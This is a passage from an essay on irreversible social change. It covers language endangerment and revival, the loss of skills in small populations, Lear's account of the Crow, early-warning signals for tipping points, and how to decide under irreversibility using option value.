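In 1991, the sociolinguist Joshua Fishman built a scale around this difference. Its eight levels run from languages that governments and schools use nationwide (level 1) to languages that only grandparents speak (level 8). At level 6, children still learn the language at home. At level 7, their parents can speak it with their own elders but use another language with the children. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003) uses six degrees, from safe to extinct. *Assessing Endangerment* (Lewis and Simons, 2010) combines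 these and a third scheme into thirteen levels. The table shows the lowest seven and roughly how hard it is to reverse the decline at each.

| Who still speaks the language | Level | UNESCO's degree | What bringing it back would mostly take |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages, and children are learning it | 6a, vigorous | Safe | Nothing |
| All ages, but only some parents pass it on | 6b, threatened | Vulnerable | Persuading the other parents |
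| Parents and older people | 7, shifting | Definitely endangered | Parents changing how they talk at home |
| Grandparents and older people | 8a, moribund | Severely endangered | Grandparents teaching children |
| A few old people who seldom get to use it | 8b, nearly extinct | Critically endangered | Recording them and training adults first |
| Nobody, but a group still identifies with it | 9, dormant | Extinct | Learning it from documents |
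| Nobody, and no group identifies with it | 10, extinct | Extinct | Documents, and people who want it |

A fall in the number of speakers is a late sign that a language is dying. Suppose 80,000 people speak a language, spread evenly over ages 0 to 80, and all parents stop passing it on in the same year. If everyone lives to 80, the language loses 1,000 speakers a year. After forty years it still has 40,000, but the youngest is 40, so hardly any of them will raise another child. The easiest way to revive the language, having parents speak it to their children, is by then mostly lost.

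Parents seldom set out to end a language. Lewis and Simons describe how a language falls out of use in some settings before it loses its speakers. Offices and factories adopt the national language, people stop expecting to hear the old one there, and parents conclude that it will be less useful to their children. Each family that switches leaves the children who still speak the old language with fewer people to talk to in it, which gives the next family more reason to switch.

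Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment on 6,511 languages, over 90% of those spoken now or recently. About 37% of these languages were losing first-language speakers or had none left. Five of the predictors predicted endangerment worldwide. Languages were more endangered if they had fewer first-language speakers, if more neighbouring languages were endangered, if there were more roads in the area, and if people there spent more years in school. They were less endangered if they bordered many other languages.

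The last result suggests that contact with other languages does little harm by itself, since people can speak several. Roads may matter because they bring in commerce and central government, and take people to the towns where both are based. But the best model explains only 34% of the variation in endangerment. Its schooling figures are national averages, and it includes no data on massacres or on schools that punished children for speaking their own language. National policies on minority-language education were not associated with less endangerment, perhaps because practice often differs from policy.

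Bromham and colleagues borrow the term *extinction debt* from biology for languages that adults speak but children do not. They expect language loss to at least triple within forty years without intervention. By the end of the century, at least 1,500 languages would have no first-language speakers, compared with about 310 in their sample now.

UNESCO's experts estimated in 2003 that dominant languages might replace about 90% of all languages by 2100. Bromham and colleagues' forecast of 1,500 lost languages is much lower, at about 23% of their sample. It is deliberately cautious because it assumes that parents who now pass on their language will keep doing so. The 90% figure would require many of those parents to stop.

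### What it took to bring languages back

Hebrew is the best-known example of a language that came back. It stopped being anyone's mother tongue in the first few centuries of the Common Era. In 1881 Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Jerusalem, where he raised his son to speak only Hebrew, and schools in the new Jewish farming settlements soon began to teach in it. In 1922 the British made it one of Palestine's three official languages, and millions of people now speak it as their first language.

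Hebrew was revived as an everyday spoken language, but it had never gone out of use. Jews had continued to pray, study and write in it, and those from different countries sometimes used it with one another. Jewish immigrants to Palestine also needed it, because they arrived speaking Yiddish, Ladino, Arabic or Russian and had no other language in common. The revived language also differs from the ancient one, since its speakers have dropped much of the biblical verb system and most no longer distinguish several of the ancient consonants. The campaign for Hebrew discouraged immigrants from passing on Yiddish and Ladino, which sped up the decline of those languages.

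Wampanoag, a language of southeastern Massachusetts, is a harder test, because its last fluent speakers died in the nineteenth century. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Mashpee Wampanoag, started a project to reclaim it, and later studied linguistics at MIT. She had unusually good material, including a complete Bible that the missionary John Eliot and his Native American collaborators printed in a closely related dialect in 1663, and deeds, wills and letters written by Wampanoag people. Related languages that still had speakers helped her work out sounds and missing words. Her daughter, born in 2004, became the first native speaker in more than a century.

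The Wampanoag now have classes, a small school and a few children who have spoken the language since infancy, but they have no town where people use it for everyday things like shopping. The jokes and lullabies that nobody wrote down are lost, and no one alive can tell whether today's speakers have the right accent.

UNESCO states that nobody can revive an extinct language without adequate documentation. Bromham and colleagues estimate that a third of the 1,500 languages have little or none. These 500 or so languages become impossible to revive when the last speaker whom someone could have recorded dies. Most of them still have speakers.

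A language with no speakers can be revived from documents only if people want to use them. *Ethnologue*, the catalogue of languages that Lewis edited, introduced the category "dormant" after members of several ethnic groups objected to seeing their languages listed as extinct. A dormant language has no speakers, but some people still consider it theirs. If they lose interest, the language won't come back, even if its grammar books survive.

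### How a small population can lose a skill

Someone learning a craft has to copy what an expert does without seeing everything that the expert knows. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, uses this gap to explain how a community could lose skills that it still needs. In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread of β, so a few surpass their teacher through luck or experiment. In each generation, average skill changes by:

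Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from copying the best person in a group, which grows with the group's size, *N*, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Skill improves only if *N* is above e^(α/β − 0.577), so harder techniques need more learners.

| Difficulty of the technique (α/β) | Learners needed to keep it |
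|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich applies this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. He estimates that about 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. If only one sex practised each craft, and children and the elderly are excluded, about 800 people could learn it. A group of that size could keep a technique with a difficulty of 7 but would slowly lose one with a difficulty of 8.

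The Tasmanians then made about two dozen kinds of tool, while people across the strait made hundreds. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 3,000 years later, and eventually the bone tools disappeared. Fish bones disappeared from the island's sites too. When Europeans offered them fish, the Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating it. If their ancestors had relied on fish, the Tasmanians had lost a food and come to prefer going without it. Henrich acknowledges a rival explanation, that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

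Other archaeologists think that the Tasmanians gave up these things because they were no longer worth the effort in a cold maritime climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived somewhere colder and used nets, bows and barbed fishing spears. Their arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

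Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing it on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make, so difficulty does not explain why they gave up bone points.

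The model also assumes that everyone copies the best person, whereas Vaesen and colleagues cite field studies in which children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had anticipated this objection and calculated that learning partly from parents slows the change without moving the threshold, but that result depends on his assumption that skill stays the same, on average, when it passes from parent to child. In an earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) found that the model largely held up under more cautious assumptions. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, add that population matters much less under a different definition of complexity.

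Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had richer toolkits. But Vaesen and colleagues consider eight studies adequate because those studies also tested other explanations, and only two of the eight found the predicted link. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which paper plane designs improved when each participant learned from one earlier maker, but not when participants learned from two or four, perhaps because those participants had too much to remember.

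The loss of a skill becomes permanent when the last person who has it dies, because there is nobody left to copy. Henrich's equation leaves this out, so in it average skill rises again if *N* recovers. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inughuit of northwest Greenland, and the survivors did not know how to build kayaks or make bows. They went without both for about forty years, though both would have helped to feed them, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again.

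Only a few hundred Inughuit then kept these crafts going, which suggests that a community doesn't have to be large to maintain them. Their history supports the simpler claim that a community can lose a useful skill by losing the few people who have it. The Inughuit recovered their lost skills because other people had kept them, and the US Navy recovered navigation by the stars in the same way.

### When the old good life stops being possible

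Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) describes a deeper kind of loss. Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst, starts from a remark by Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, about the time when the buffalo disappeared and his people moved to a reservation in Montana: "After this nothing happened." Lear takes the remark almost literally, although Plenty Coups had since married, led his people into farming and testified before Congress.

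Crow honour centred on *counting coups*, acts of bravery against an enemy. A warrior might plant a stick in the ground in battle and defend that spot to the death. On the reservation, the government outlawed war between tribes, and stealing a rival's horses became a matter for the local police, as The Point's *On Preservation* recounts. A man could still plant a stick, but nothing he did with it would count as a coup. A review in The New York Review of Books gives Lear's comparison with ordering a buffalo burger. If the last buffalo is dead, the customer can't have what he orders, but in a world without restaurants he could not even order.

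The Crow's names, their dances and much of what they prayed for had also come from war, so its end affected people who had never fought. Pretty Shield, a medicine woman, said of raising children on the reservation that she was trying to live a life she did not understand. Lear calls this "the real loss of a point of view". After such a loss, people's approval of their new life is especially weak evidence in its favor, because they can no longer judge it by the old standards.

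Plenty Coups did not despair. As a boy he had reported a dream that foretold the end of the old life and told him to listen and learn from others, as the chickadee does. He urged young Crow to study what white people knew, and led delegations to Washington that helped the tribe keep much of its land. Lear calls this *radical hope*, meaning hope for a good future among people who do not yet have the concepts to say what would be good about it. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought that cooperating with the government was dishonourable. Lear says both men deserve respect, though the reviewer thinks his account favours Plenty Coups.

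The evidence for this is thin. Toole notes that Plenty Coups told his story through a translator to a white writer, Frank Linderman, who chose what to publish. Later Crow history also suggests that Lear overstates how completely the old concepts had died. During the Second World War Joe Medicine Crow, who had grown up on the reservation, touched a living enemy, took his weapon, led a war party and stole horses from SS officers. Crow elders recognised these as the four deeds that make a war chief, so people still knew the standard sixty years after the move to the reservation. But Medicine Crow had the chance to meet it only because of a world war, and most Crow never had that chance.

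In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives outsiders a reason to care about such losses. He argues that people are as fallible about how to live as about anything else, so they should try different "experiments of living" and find out in practice what each is worth. A custom records what other people learned from experience, but those people may have drawn the wrong lesson or lived in different circumstances. Mill also thought people who stop seeing diversity soon become unable to imagine it.

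If forty villages live in four different ways and then all adopt one of them, people can no longer observe how the other three work out. This should worry piecemeal reformers, because trial and error works badly with nothing to compare the result against. Each surviving alternative also has option value, since people can still adopt it later.

Lear's account makes Mill's argument harder to apply. Outsiders can compare how long people live or how much they own, but may lack the concepts to see what made a life admirable to the people who lived it. Mill overlooked this problem when he called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them, a group in which he would probably have included the Crow. His own point about fallibility is a good argument against that exception.

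### Losses that people choose

None of this gives outsiders a right to make people preserve their way of life. People who leave a village may want wages, a doctor nearby or a say in whom they marry, and a linguist who wants them to stay does not have to go without these things. UNESCO accepts that speakers, not outsiders, keep or abandon a language. Mill disliked Mormon polygamy but opposed forcing the Mormons to give it up, as long as unhappy members could leave. Preserving a way of life also teaches us little about what is worth wanting if it survives only because people are trapped in it.

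People can also give up a language for mistaken reasons. UNESCO describes indigenous parents who blame their language for their poverty and stop using it to spare their children discrimination. Some believe that a child must choose between the old language and the national one. But Bromham and colleagues cite research suggesting that children who study partly in their first language typically do better at school overall, and no worse in the national language. If parents would have kept both languages had they known this, giving one up was a mistake, even if nobody forced them to.

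Some practices are better lost. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet, breaking the bones, to make them marriageable. A family that stopped on its own risked leaving a daughter without a husband. In the 1890s, reformers began organising families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In one rural county south of Beijing, nearly all girls born before 1890 had bound feet, but almost none born around 1919 did. In the hysteresis model, too, a custom can flip if enough people change at once. Some historians attribute the decline of footbinding more to factory cloth, which made girls' spinning at home less valuable.

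Foot-binding would be easy to revive, since it takes only a strip of cloth, but its end is practically irreversible because hardly anyone wants it back. Ending it was still hard on the women whose feet were already bound. Officials made some of them unbind their feet, which hurt, and bound feet went from a sign of a good upbringing to an embarrassment. Like the Crow warriors, these women had met a standard that then disappeared. They deserved kindness for that, but their loss didn't justify continuing the practice.

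### What records can keep

Nobody should revive foot-binding, so a record of it is enough. Later generations can learn about it from the shoes in museums and from researchers' interviews with some of the last women who wore them, without any girl going through it.

Written records are not always enough to revive a lost skill. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, in 1989, and needed more of it about a decade later. By then, most of the people who had made it were gone. Engineers followed the surviving records, but the new material did not work properly. The original process had left in an impurity that the material needed, and modern cleaning methods removed it. The original makers had not recorded that the impurity mattered because they did not know it did.

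A film of an expert at work has the same weakness, since the expert may not know which habits matter. It would probably help to also film the expert correcting beginners' mistakes. Carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan go further by rebuilding the main buildings every twenty years, so that someone who learns at one rebuilding can teach at the next.

Recording a language is most useful while its speakers can still answer questions. UNESCO notes that the work often helps speakers recover words and knowledge they had stopped using, and that speakers increasingly want to control what happens to the results. A community that trusts the archive will probably contribute more to it. But recordings can't replace raising children in a language. Baird's daughter became a native speaker of Wampanoag because her parents spoke it to her at home.

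## Whether a threshold can be detected before it is crossed

A language survives only if children learn it, so linguists can often tell decades ahead that a language is dying. For most changes in values, nobody knows what equivalent sign to look for. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general *early-warning signal*, a measurable pattern that appears before a system crosses a threshold and that they could use without understanding the system in detail.

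### Slow recovery as a warning

Suppose nearly everyone in a village helps with the harvest, until a quarrel keeps some families at home. If the custom is secure, their neighbours' expectations bring them back within a year or two. If the custom is close to collapse, those expectations are weaker and the families may stay away for ten years, even though turnout looked much the same as ever before the quarrel.

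Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that this *critical slowing down* occurs as a system gradually approaches a threshold like the one in the hysteresis model. In that model, a custom just short of the threshold (*r* = −0.38) recovers from a small disturbance about ten times more slowly than a healthy one. The most direct test is to disturb a system slightly and time its recovery. Researchers can rarely do this to a society, so they usually study how it recovers from disturbances that happen anyway.

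Suppose someone records each year how far the harvest turnout is above or below normal. Each year's gap equals a fraction φ of the previous year's gap, plus a new shock. This fraction is the *autocorrelation*, which measures how alike successive readings are. If the shocks have variance σ², the variance of the gaps, *v*, settles where *v* = φ²*v* + σ², which gives:

*v* = σ²/(1 − φ²)

| Autocorrelation (φ) | Share of a shock left after five years | Variance of the readings |
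|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33σ² |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96σ² |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.3σ² |

When φ, the fraction of one year's deviation in turnout that carries over to the next, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the typical swing in turnout doubles, even though the shocks are no larger. Researchers therefore look for measurements that become more similar from one year to the next while their overall spread widens.

The method has worked in at least one large experiment. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter et al., 2011) describes how researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years until its food web reorganised. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the reorganisation was complete. The researchers also monitored a neighbouring lake that they had left alone, which helped them rule out causes such as the weather. Researchers studying a whole society have no equivalent society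 to use as a control.

### Signals in past societies

*European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Downey, Haas and Shennan, 2016) looked for the same pattern in early farming populations in nine regions of Europe. The researchers estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates collected for each period. In seven of the nine regions, autocorrelation and variance both rose before the population collapsed. The researchers used simulations to argue that dating errors and uneven sampling probably did not cause the pattern. But they measured only population, which can collapse without any change in what people value.

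*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) examines five transformations in the American Southwest between about 500 and 1300 CE, in which Pueblo farmers adopted new beliefs, social practices and building styles. Tree rings in surviving timbers show when each tree was cut down, so the researchers could count the trees cut each year for eight centuries. They treated this count as an indirect sign of confidence in the existing way of life, since people who expect to leave or fear violence probably build less.

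Autocorrelation rose before four of the five transformations, and random data with similar rhythms would show so consistent a rise only about 1 time in 260. Bad years for maize don't explain the pattern, because equally bad years often passed without any transformation. Autocorrelation did not rise before the last change, the largest and hardest to reverse, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late 1200s. The researchers attribute this departure to drought and other outside pressures, although they accept that the record for those decades may be too short and noisy to reveal a signal.

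Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, reached a different conclusion about part of the same region. They found that variation in settlement size rose before the changes at both Mesa Verde, which more than 20,000 people abandoned by 1300, and Zuni, where people moved from scattered houses into large planned towns but stayed in the area. The increase was larger at Mesa Verde, but two cases are too few to show that a larger increase means a more permanent change.

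The disagreement about the final departure probably comes from what each team measured. Spielmann and colleagues compared settlements in fifty-year intervals, which are too long to show how quickly anything recovered. Settlement sizes also vary more whenever a few villages grow and the rest do not, even without critical slowing down. Their results support the weaker claim that these societies became more uneven before they reorganised.

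### Thresholds that give no warning

Critical slowing down occurs only if a system approaches its threshold gradually. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a rare extreme event, or a sudden and permanent change in outside conditions, can push a stable system straight past its threshold. For example, an invading army can end a custom that was recovering well from ordinary disturbances. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings add that some kinds of sudden transition may give no warning.

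People may see few signs of a threshold even when they approach it gradually. *The Invisible Cliff* models a farming population that settles empty land, grows at a high, steady rate for a long time, and then passes quickly from comfort to hunger. Its members have few ways to foresee this more than several generations in advance, because the good years do not gradually get worse.

The signal can also come too late when change is fast. According to *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026), the method assumes that a system stays close to its resting state while conditions slowly change. If conditions change faster than the system can adjust, the slowdown may become detectable only long after the point of no return. Lohmann is writing about the climate, but the same problem would affect a society whose members took twenty years to adjust to a technology that spread in five.

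Data on values are also far too sparse. The World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, completed seven rounds between 1981 and 2022. An estimate of φ from *n* readings has a standard error of roughly √((1 − φ²)/*n*). If the true φ is 0.5, seven readings give a standard error of about 0.33, so the estimate could easily be 0.2 or 0.8. A warning requires evidence that φ has risen, so φ must be estimated at least twice. The Pueblo study mostly used sixty years of annual counts for each estimate, and even two separate sixty-year records would not reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.7.

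If a value takes five years to recover from a shock, researchers need decades of data to see whether recovery is slowing, even if social media gives them a reading of people's opinions every hour. Changes in how the data are collected can also look like a warning sign. If a pollster halves the number of people in each survey, the variance due to sampling doubles, even if nobody's opinions have changed.

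### Warnings without a threshold

The studies of past societies share another weakness, which Boettiger and Hastings call the prosecutor's fallacy. In a 1968 California case, an expert put the odds of a random person matching a criminal's description at less than 1 in 12 million. The prosecution treated this as the chance that the accused was innocent, but in a large city several innocent people might match. Researchers make a similar mistake if they find warning signals before known collapses and conclude that the signals predict collapse.

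In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so that none was approaching a threshold. In 266 runs, the population died out by chance. These runs were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, because chance extinction takes several bad years in a row, which make successive readings more alike and more spread out. Anyone who studied only these 266 runs would have thought that the warning signals worked.

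The Neolithic and Pueblo researchers also chose periods that they knew had ended in collapse or transformation. Their statistical tests reduce the chance that the signals were random noise, but they do not show how often the same signals appeared when no collapse followed. To find that out, researchers would need to apply the method to many societies that stayed stable, preferably without knowing beforehand which ones had.

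A real slowdown can be ambiguous too. Scheffer and colleagues note that it may also occur before a large but smooth change that people could reverse by restoring the old conditions. Lohmann doubts that researchers can yet distinguish major tipping points from gradual, reversible changes or minor reorganisations of the climate. Researchers need a detailed model of the system to interpret a slowdown, although the signals were supposed to make such a model unnecessary.

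Predicting the date of a transition is harder still. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested three prediction methods on simulated data from a system that had no tipping point. One method produced a date every time, another in about three-quarters of the runs, and the third in about half. When they allowed for uncertainty in the real observations of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation, predictions of its collapse ranged from 2050 to never. They have more confidence in evidence that the circulation has become less stable, since that evidence does not depend on predicting when, or whether, it will collapse.

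A prediction of the year in which a moral norm will become irreversible deserves very little trust. The researcher making it would have neither the physical laws nor the measurements from thousands of places that oceanographers at least have.

Machine learning may eventually help detect thresholds before they are crossed. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) reports that machine learning can detect tipping points in artificial data, but that researchers have rarely tried it on real data. To use it on values, they would also need many recorded examples of changes in norms, some that became irreversible and some that did not, and no such collection exists.

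### How much an alarm should change someone's mind

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if few changes in values are close to a threshold. Suppose researchers monitor 1,000 changes, and 20 of them are close to a threshold. A detector that catches 80% of those 20 but also goes off for 10% of the other 980 would give 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

| | Near a threshold | Not near a threshold | Total |
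|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are correct. An alarm still raises the estimated chance of a threshold from 2% to 14%, which justifies a closer look. Without an alarm, the chance falls to about 0.5%, but the four changes the detector missed may be the ones that matter most.

The 2% is invented, since nobody knows how common such thresholds are among values. Evidence from ecology suggests that the true figure could be low. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites an extensive analysis of field data that rarely detected thresholds at which a small change in conditions had a large effect. But thresholds may be hard to detect, and values may have more of them than ecosystems do because people copy one another.

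Making the detector stricter would reduce false alarms, but it would usually miss more real thresholds. Boettiger and Hastings examine this trade-off in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*. If a stricter version goes off for 1% of safe changes and catches only 40% of dangerous ones, about 45% of its alarms are correct, but it misses 12 of the 20 real thresholds.

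A second, independent test would help more. If another detector with the original accuracy examined the 114 alarms, 57% of those it confirmed would be correct. Rising variance does not independently confirm rising autocorrelation, because φ determines both in the formula above. Better confirmation would come from a different kind of evidence, such as finding that hardly anyone can still do without the new arrangement.

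Researchers can also be more selective and monitor only norms that people follow mainly because others do. If 20% of these norms are near a threshold, two-thirds of the original detector's alarms will be correct.

### What people hide and how they react

People often conceal their opinions from the researchers who measure them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes *preference falsification*, in which people publicly support what they privately dislike because they would lose friends, work or their freedom if they were honest. Public opinion can then change without visible warning.

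Suppose ten villagers privately dislike a custom, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. One will speak out alone. Two need two people to go first, and the remaining seven need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first villager speaks, nobody joins in, and the custom looks safe. Now suppose that one of the two villagers who needed two others to go first becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That person joins the first, the two of them are enough for the villager who still needs two, and soon all ten have spoken out. A survey the day before would have found one open critic in either case.

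Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. When pollsters asked East Germans in 1990 whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier, only 5% said yes without qualification, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. People may misremember what they expected, but most respondents had taken part in or lived through the events, and had known at least their own private opinions.

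Concealment can also make a change look more permanent than it is. In a 2020 study, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Telling them the true level of support made them more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. An observer who relied on public statements would have overestimated how hard the norm was to change. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, though people who fear punishment may not trust a promise of anonymity.

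*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) shows how small the difference can be between failing and succeeding to change a group's convention. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups and repeatedly paired members at random to name a pictured face. Partners earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they did not, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had been told to keep using a different name.

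Where this committed minority made up at most 21% of the group, it failed, and on average only 6% of the other members were using its name at the end. Where it made up 25% or more, most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, one extra person made the difference. In a group of 24, for example, five people are 21% and six are 25%. Counting only the ordinary members who had switched would have given little warning, because few switch until the minority is large enough.

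Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to apply everywhere. Their participants cared about matching and had no reason to prefer one name over another, whereas people may keep a moral norm even when doing so harms them considerably. Crossing this threshold also does not make a change irreversible. A new minority of the same size could presumably bring the old name back, unless people had forgotten it or come to prefer the new one. A method that detected tipping points perfectly could therefore still be poor at detecting points of no return.

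Expert judgement has not provided a reliable way to detect thresholds either. In a forecasting tournament whose results appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, teams of social scientists predicted monthly changes in American society over a year, including political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. On average, they were no more accurate than the combined guesses of ordinary people or simple statistical methods, such as assuming the future would resemble the past average. The tournament began during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which made the year unusually hard to predict. Teams with expertise in the subject did somewhat better. But these were one-year forecasts of things researchers already measured, which should be easier to predict than the moment when a change in values becomes irreversible.

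A published warning can also change what it predicts. Scheffer and colleagues note that when traders discover a predictable pattern in financial markets, they profit from it until it disappears. People who hear that a custom is near collapse might rally to save it, or they might abandon it sooner to avoid being the last to keep it. Either response would make it hard to judge the detector's accuracy from what happened afterward.

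David Collingridge described a related problem with new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought its worst effect was the dust it threw up from unsurfaced roads. Better statistics could not have helped the commissioners foresee the effects of suburbs that nobody had yet built.

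*Collingridge's dilemma* applies most strongly to harms. People can often find out how hard a technology would be to give up long before they know whether they should give it up. In 1920, city officials could have counted how many residents still lived within walking distance of work, even though they could not have foreseen how cars would affect children's freedom to play outside.

### Testing the way back

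Measuring reversibility directly has a large advantage over looking for a threshold, because it works even if no threshold exists. It involves estimating how much of a change people could undo now and whether that amount is shrinking.

The most informative test is a *trial reversal*, in which people temporarily undo part of a change and observe the result. The Haifa day-care centres ran one unintentionally when they dropped their fine for lateness, and lateness did not fall at all in the following weeks. Stockholm's results were more encouraging. From January to July 2006, the city charged drivers to enter its centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%. After the charge ended, traffic rose again but stayed 5% to 10% below its old level, so between about half and three-quarters of the change had reversed within months.

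This fraction is worth recording whenever a city or organisation runs such a trial. If 75% of a change reverses in one trial, 60% in the next and 40% in a third, the change is probably becoming harder to undo, even if nobody knows exactly when it will become irreversible. If several places ran the trial at randomly chosen times, researchers could separate its effects from those of the weather or the economy.

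Trial reversals can also show what people want once they have tried the alternative, which a survey beforehand can miss. Most Stockholm residents opposed the city's congestion charge before its 2006 trial began, but after the trial ended, a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to bring the charge back in a referendum that September.

A short trial misses slow changes. Nobody sells a house because a street is closed to cars for a month, and people who know that the old rules will return may wait for them. A trial can also be too small, since a modest reversal may fail where a larger one would succeed, as in Arthur's contest between two technologies.

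Some reversals would be wrong even as trials, such as bringing back foot-binding in one county to find out whether its abolition would last. Officials who benefit from an arrangement may also refuse to test it, and such a refusal is worth noting.

*Fallback drills* test whether people can still manage without something they have come to rely on. A hospital might read its scans without AI for a day, or a town might use only cash. The result can depend on who takes part. Suppose only 3 of a hospital's 20 radiologists can still read scans reliably on their own. If the hospital asks for three volunteers, those three will probably come forward and the drill will succeed. If it draws three names at random, there is a 60% chance that none of them can read scans reliably without AI.

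Staff who know the date of a drill can prepare for it, so a surprise drill is a better test, but someone must be ready to step in before a patient is harmed. Even a surprise drill misses slow problems, such as a shortage of people to train the next generation. It also doesn't measure willingness, since a town that can manage with cash for a day may not want to do so again. Drills give staff practice, so those who take part may become better prepared than colleagues who never do. This helps the hospital but makes the results a poor guide to places that hold no drills.

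*Counting surviving alternatives* shows whether people would have anything to return to, but a simple count ignores how many people follow each alternative. Suppose 40 villages live in four ways, with ten villages following each. If the split changes so that 34 villages follow one way and two follow each of the others, the simple count is still four. A better measure is the *effective number* of alternatives, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each way's share of the villages. In this example, it falls from 4 to about 1.4.

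This measure overlooks cases where alternatives that look separate depend on the same thing, such as four schools with different philosophies that all use one company's software to plan lessons. It also doesn't show whether an alternative can recruit new members, though ten households of young families may have better prospects than a hundred of pensioners. And it can miss a shift that affects everyone equally, as when AI users' values move in the same direction without becoming more alike.

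The remaining test is to compare people's values with a *fixed baseline* by asking the same questions in the same words for decades. This corrects for shifting baselines and costs little. It shows how far values have moved but not whether they could move back, so it works best alongside trials and drills. Somebody must also have chosen the right questions before the change began. A survey designed in 1970, for example, would probably not have asked how people felt about confiding in a machine.

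Words can also change their meaning. Someone who said in 1950 that privacy mattered may have been thinking of curtains and sealed letters, while someone saying it now may be thinking of location data. Their answers would look identical in a table, though their standards might have little in common. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about particular cases, such as whether a parent may read a sixteen-year-old's letters without permission, but such a question becomes less useful once few teenagers receive letters.

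## Choosing what to do when the threshold cannot be located

A council can run every test of reversibility and still have to decide without knowing whether its next step is the one that nobody will undo. In the 1970s, economists studied the similar problem of how to decide whether to build on wild land that nobody could later restore.

### What waiting is worth

Analysts commonly replaced each uncertain benefit with its average and then chose as if the average were certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that this leads to irreversible choices too often, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. He used the example of a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, also argued for more caution about irreversible damage to the environment. Fisher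 (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later admitted that generations of analysts, himself included, had used averages in this way.

Economists call the extra worth of keeping later choices open *option value*. Suppose a school district is deciding whether to stop teaching in the local language and use only the national one. Switching now saves money and helps pupils who later move away, which is worth 14 on some scale that the district accepts. In the long run the switch turns out either well (+20) or badly (−40), with equal chances. By the time everyone can see the result, too few people speak the local language to teach it again. The average value of switching now is:

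14 + ½(20) + ½(−40) = 4

A district that looks only at this average will switch. If it waits, it gives up the 14 but may learn how the switch would go, perhaps from neighbouring districts that have already tried it. It would then switch only if it learned that the switch would go well, so waiting and learning is worth ½(20) + ½(0) = 10. If it learns nothing, it should keep the local language, which is worth 0, because a late switch is worth −10 on average. If the chance of learning in time is *p*, waiting is worth 10*p*, which is better than switching now only if *p* is above 40%.

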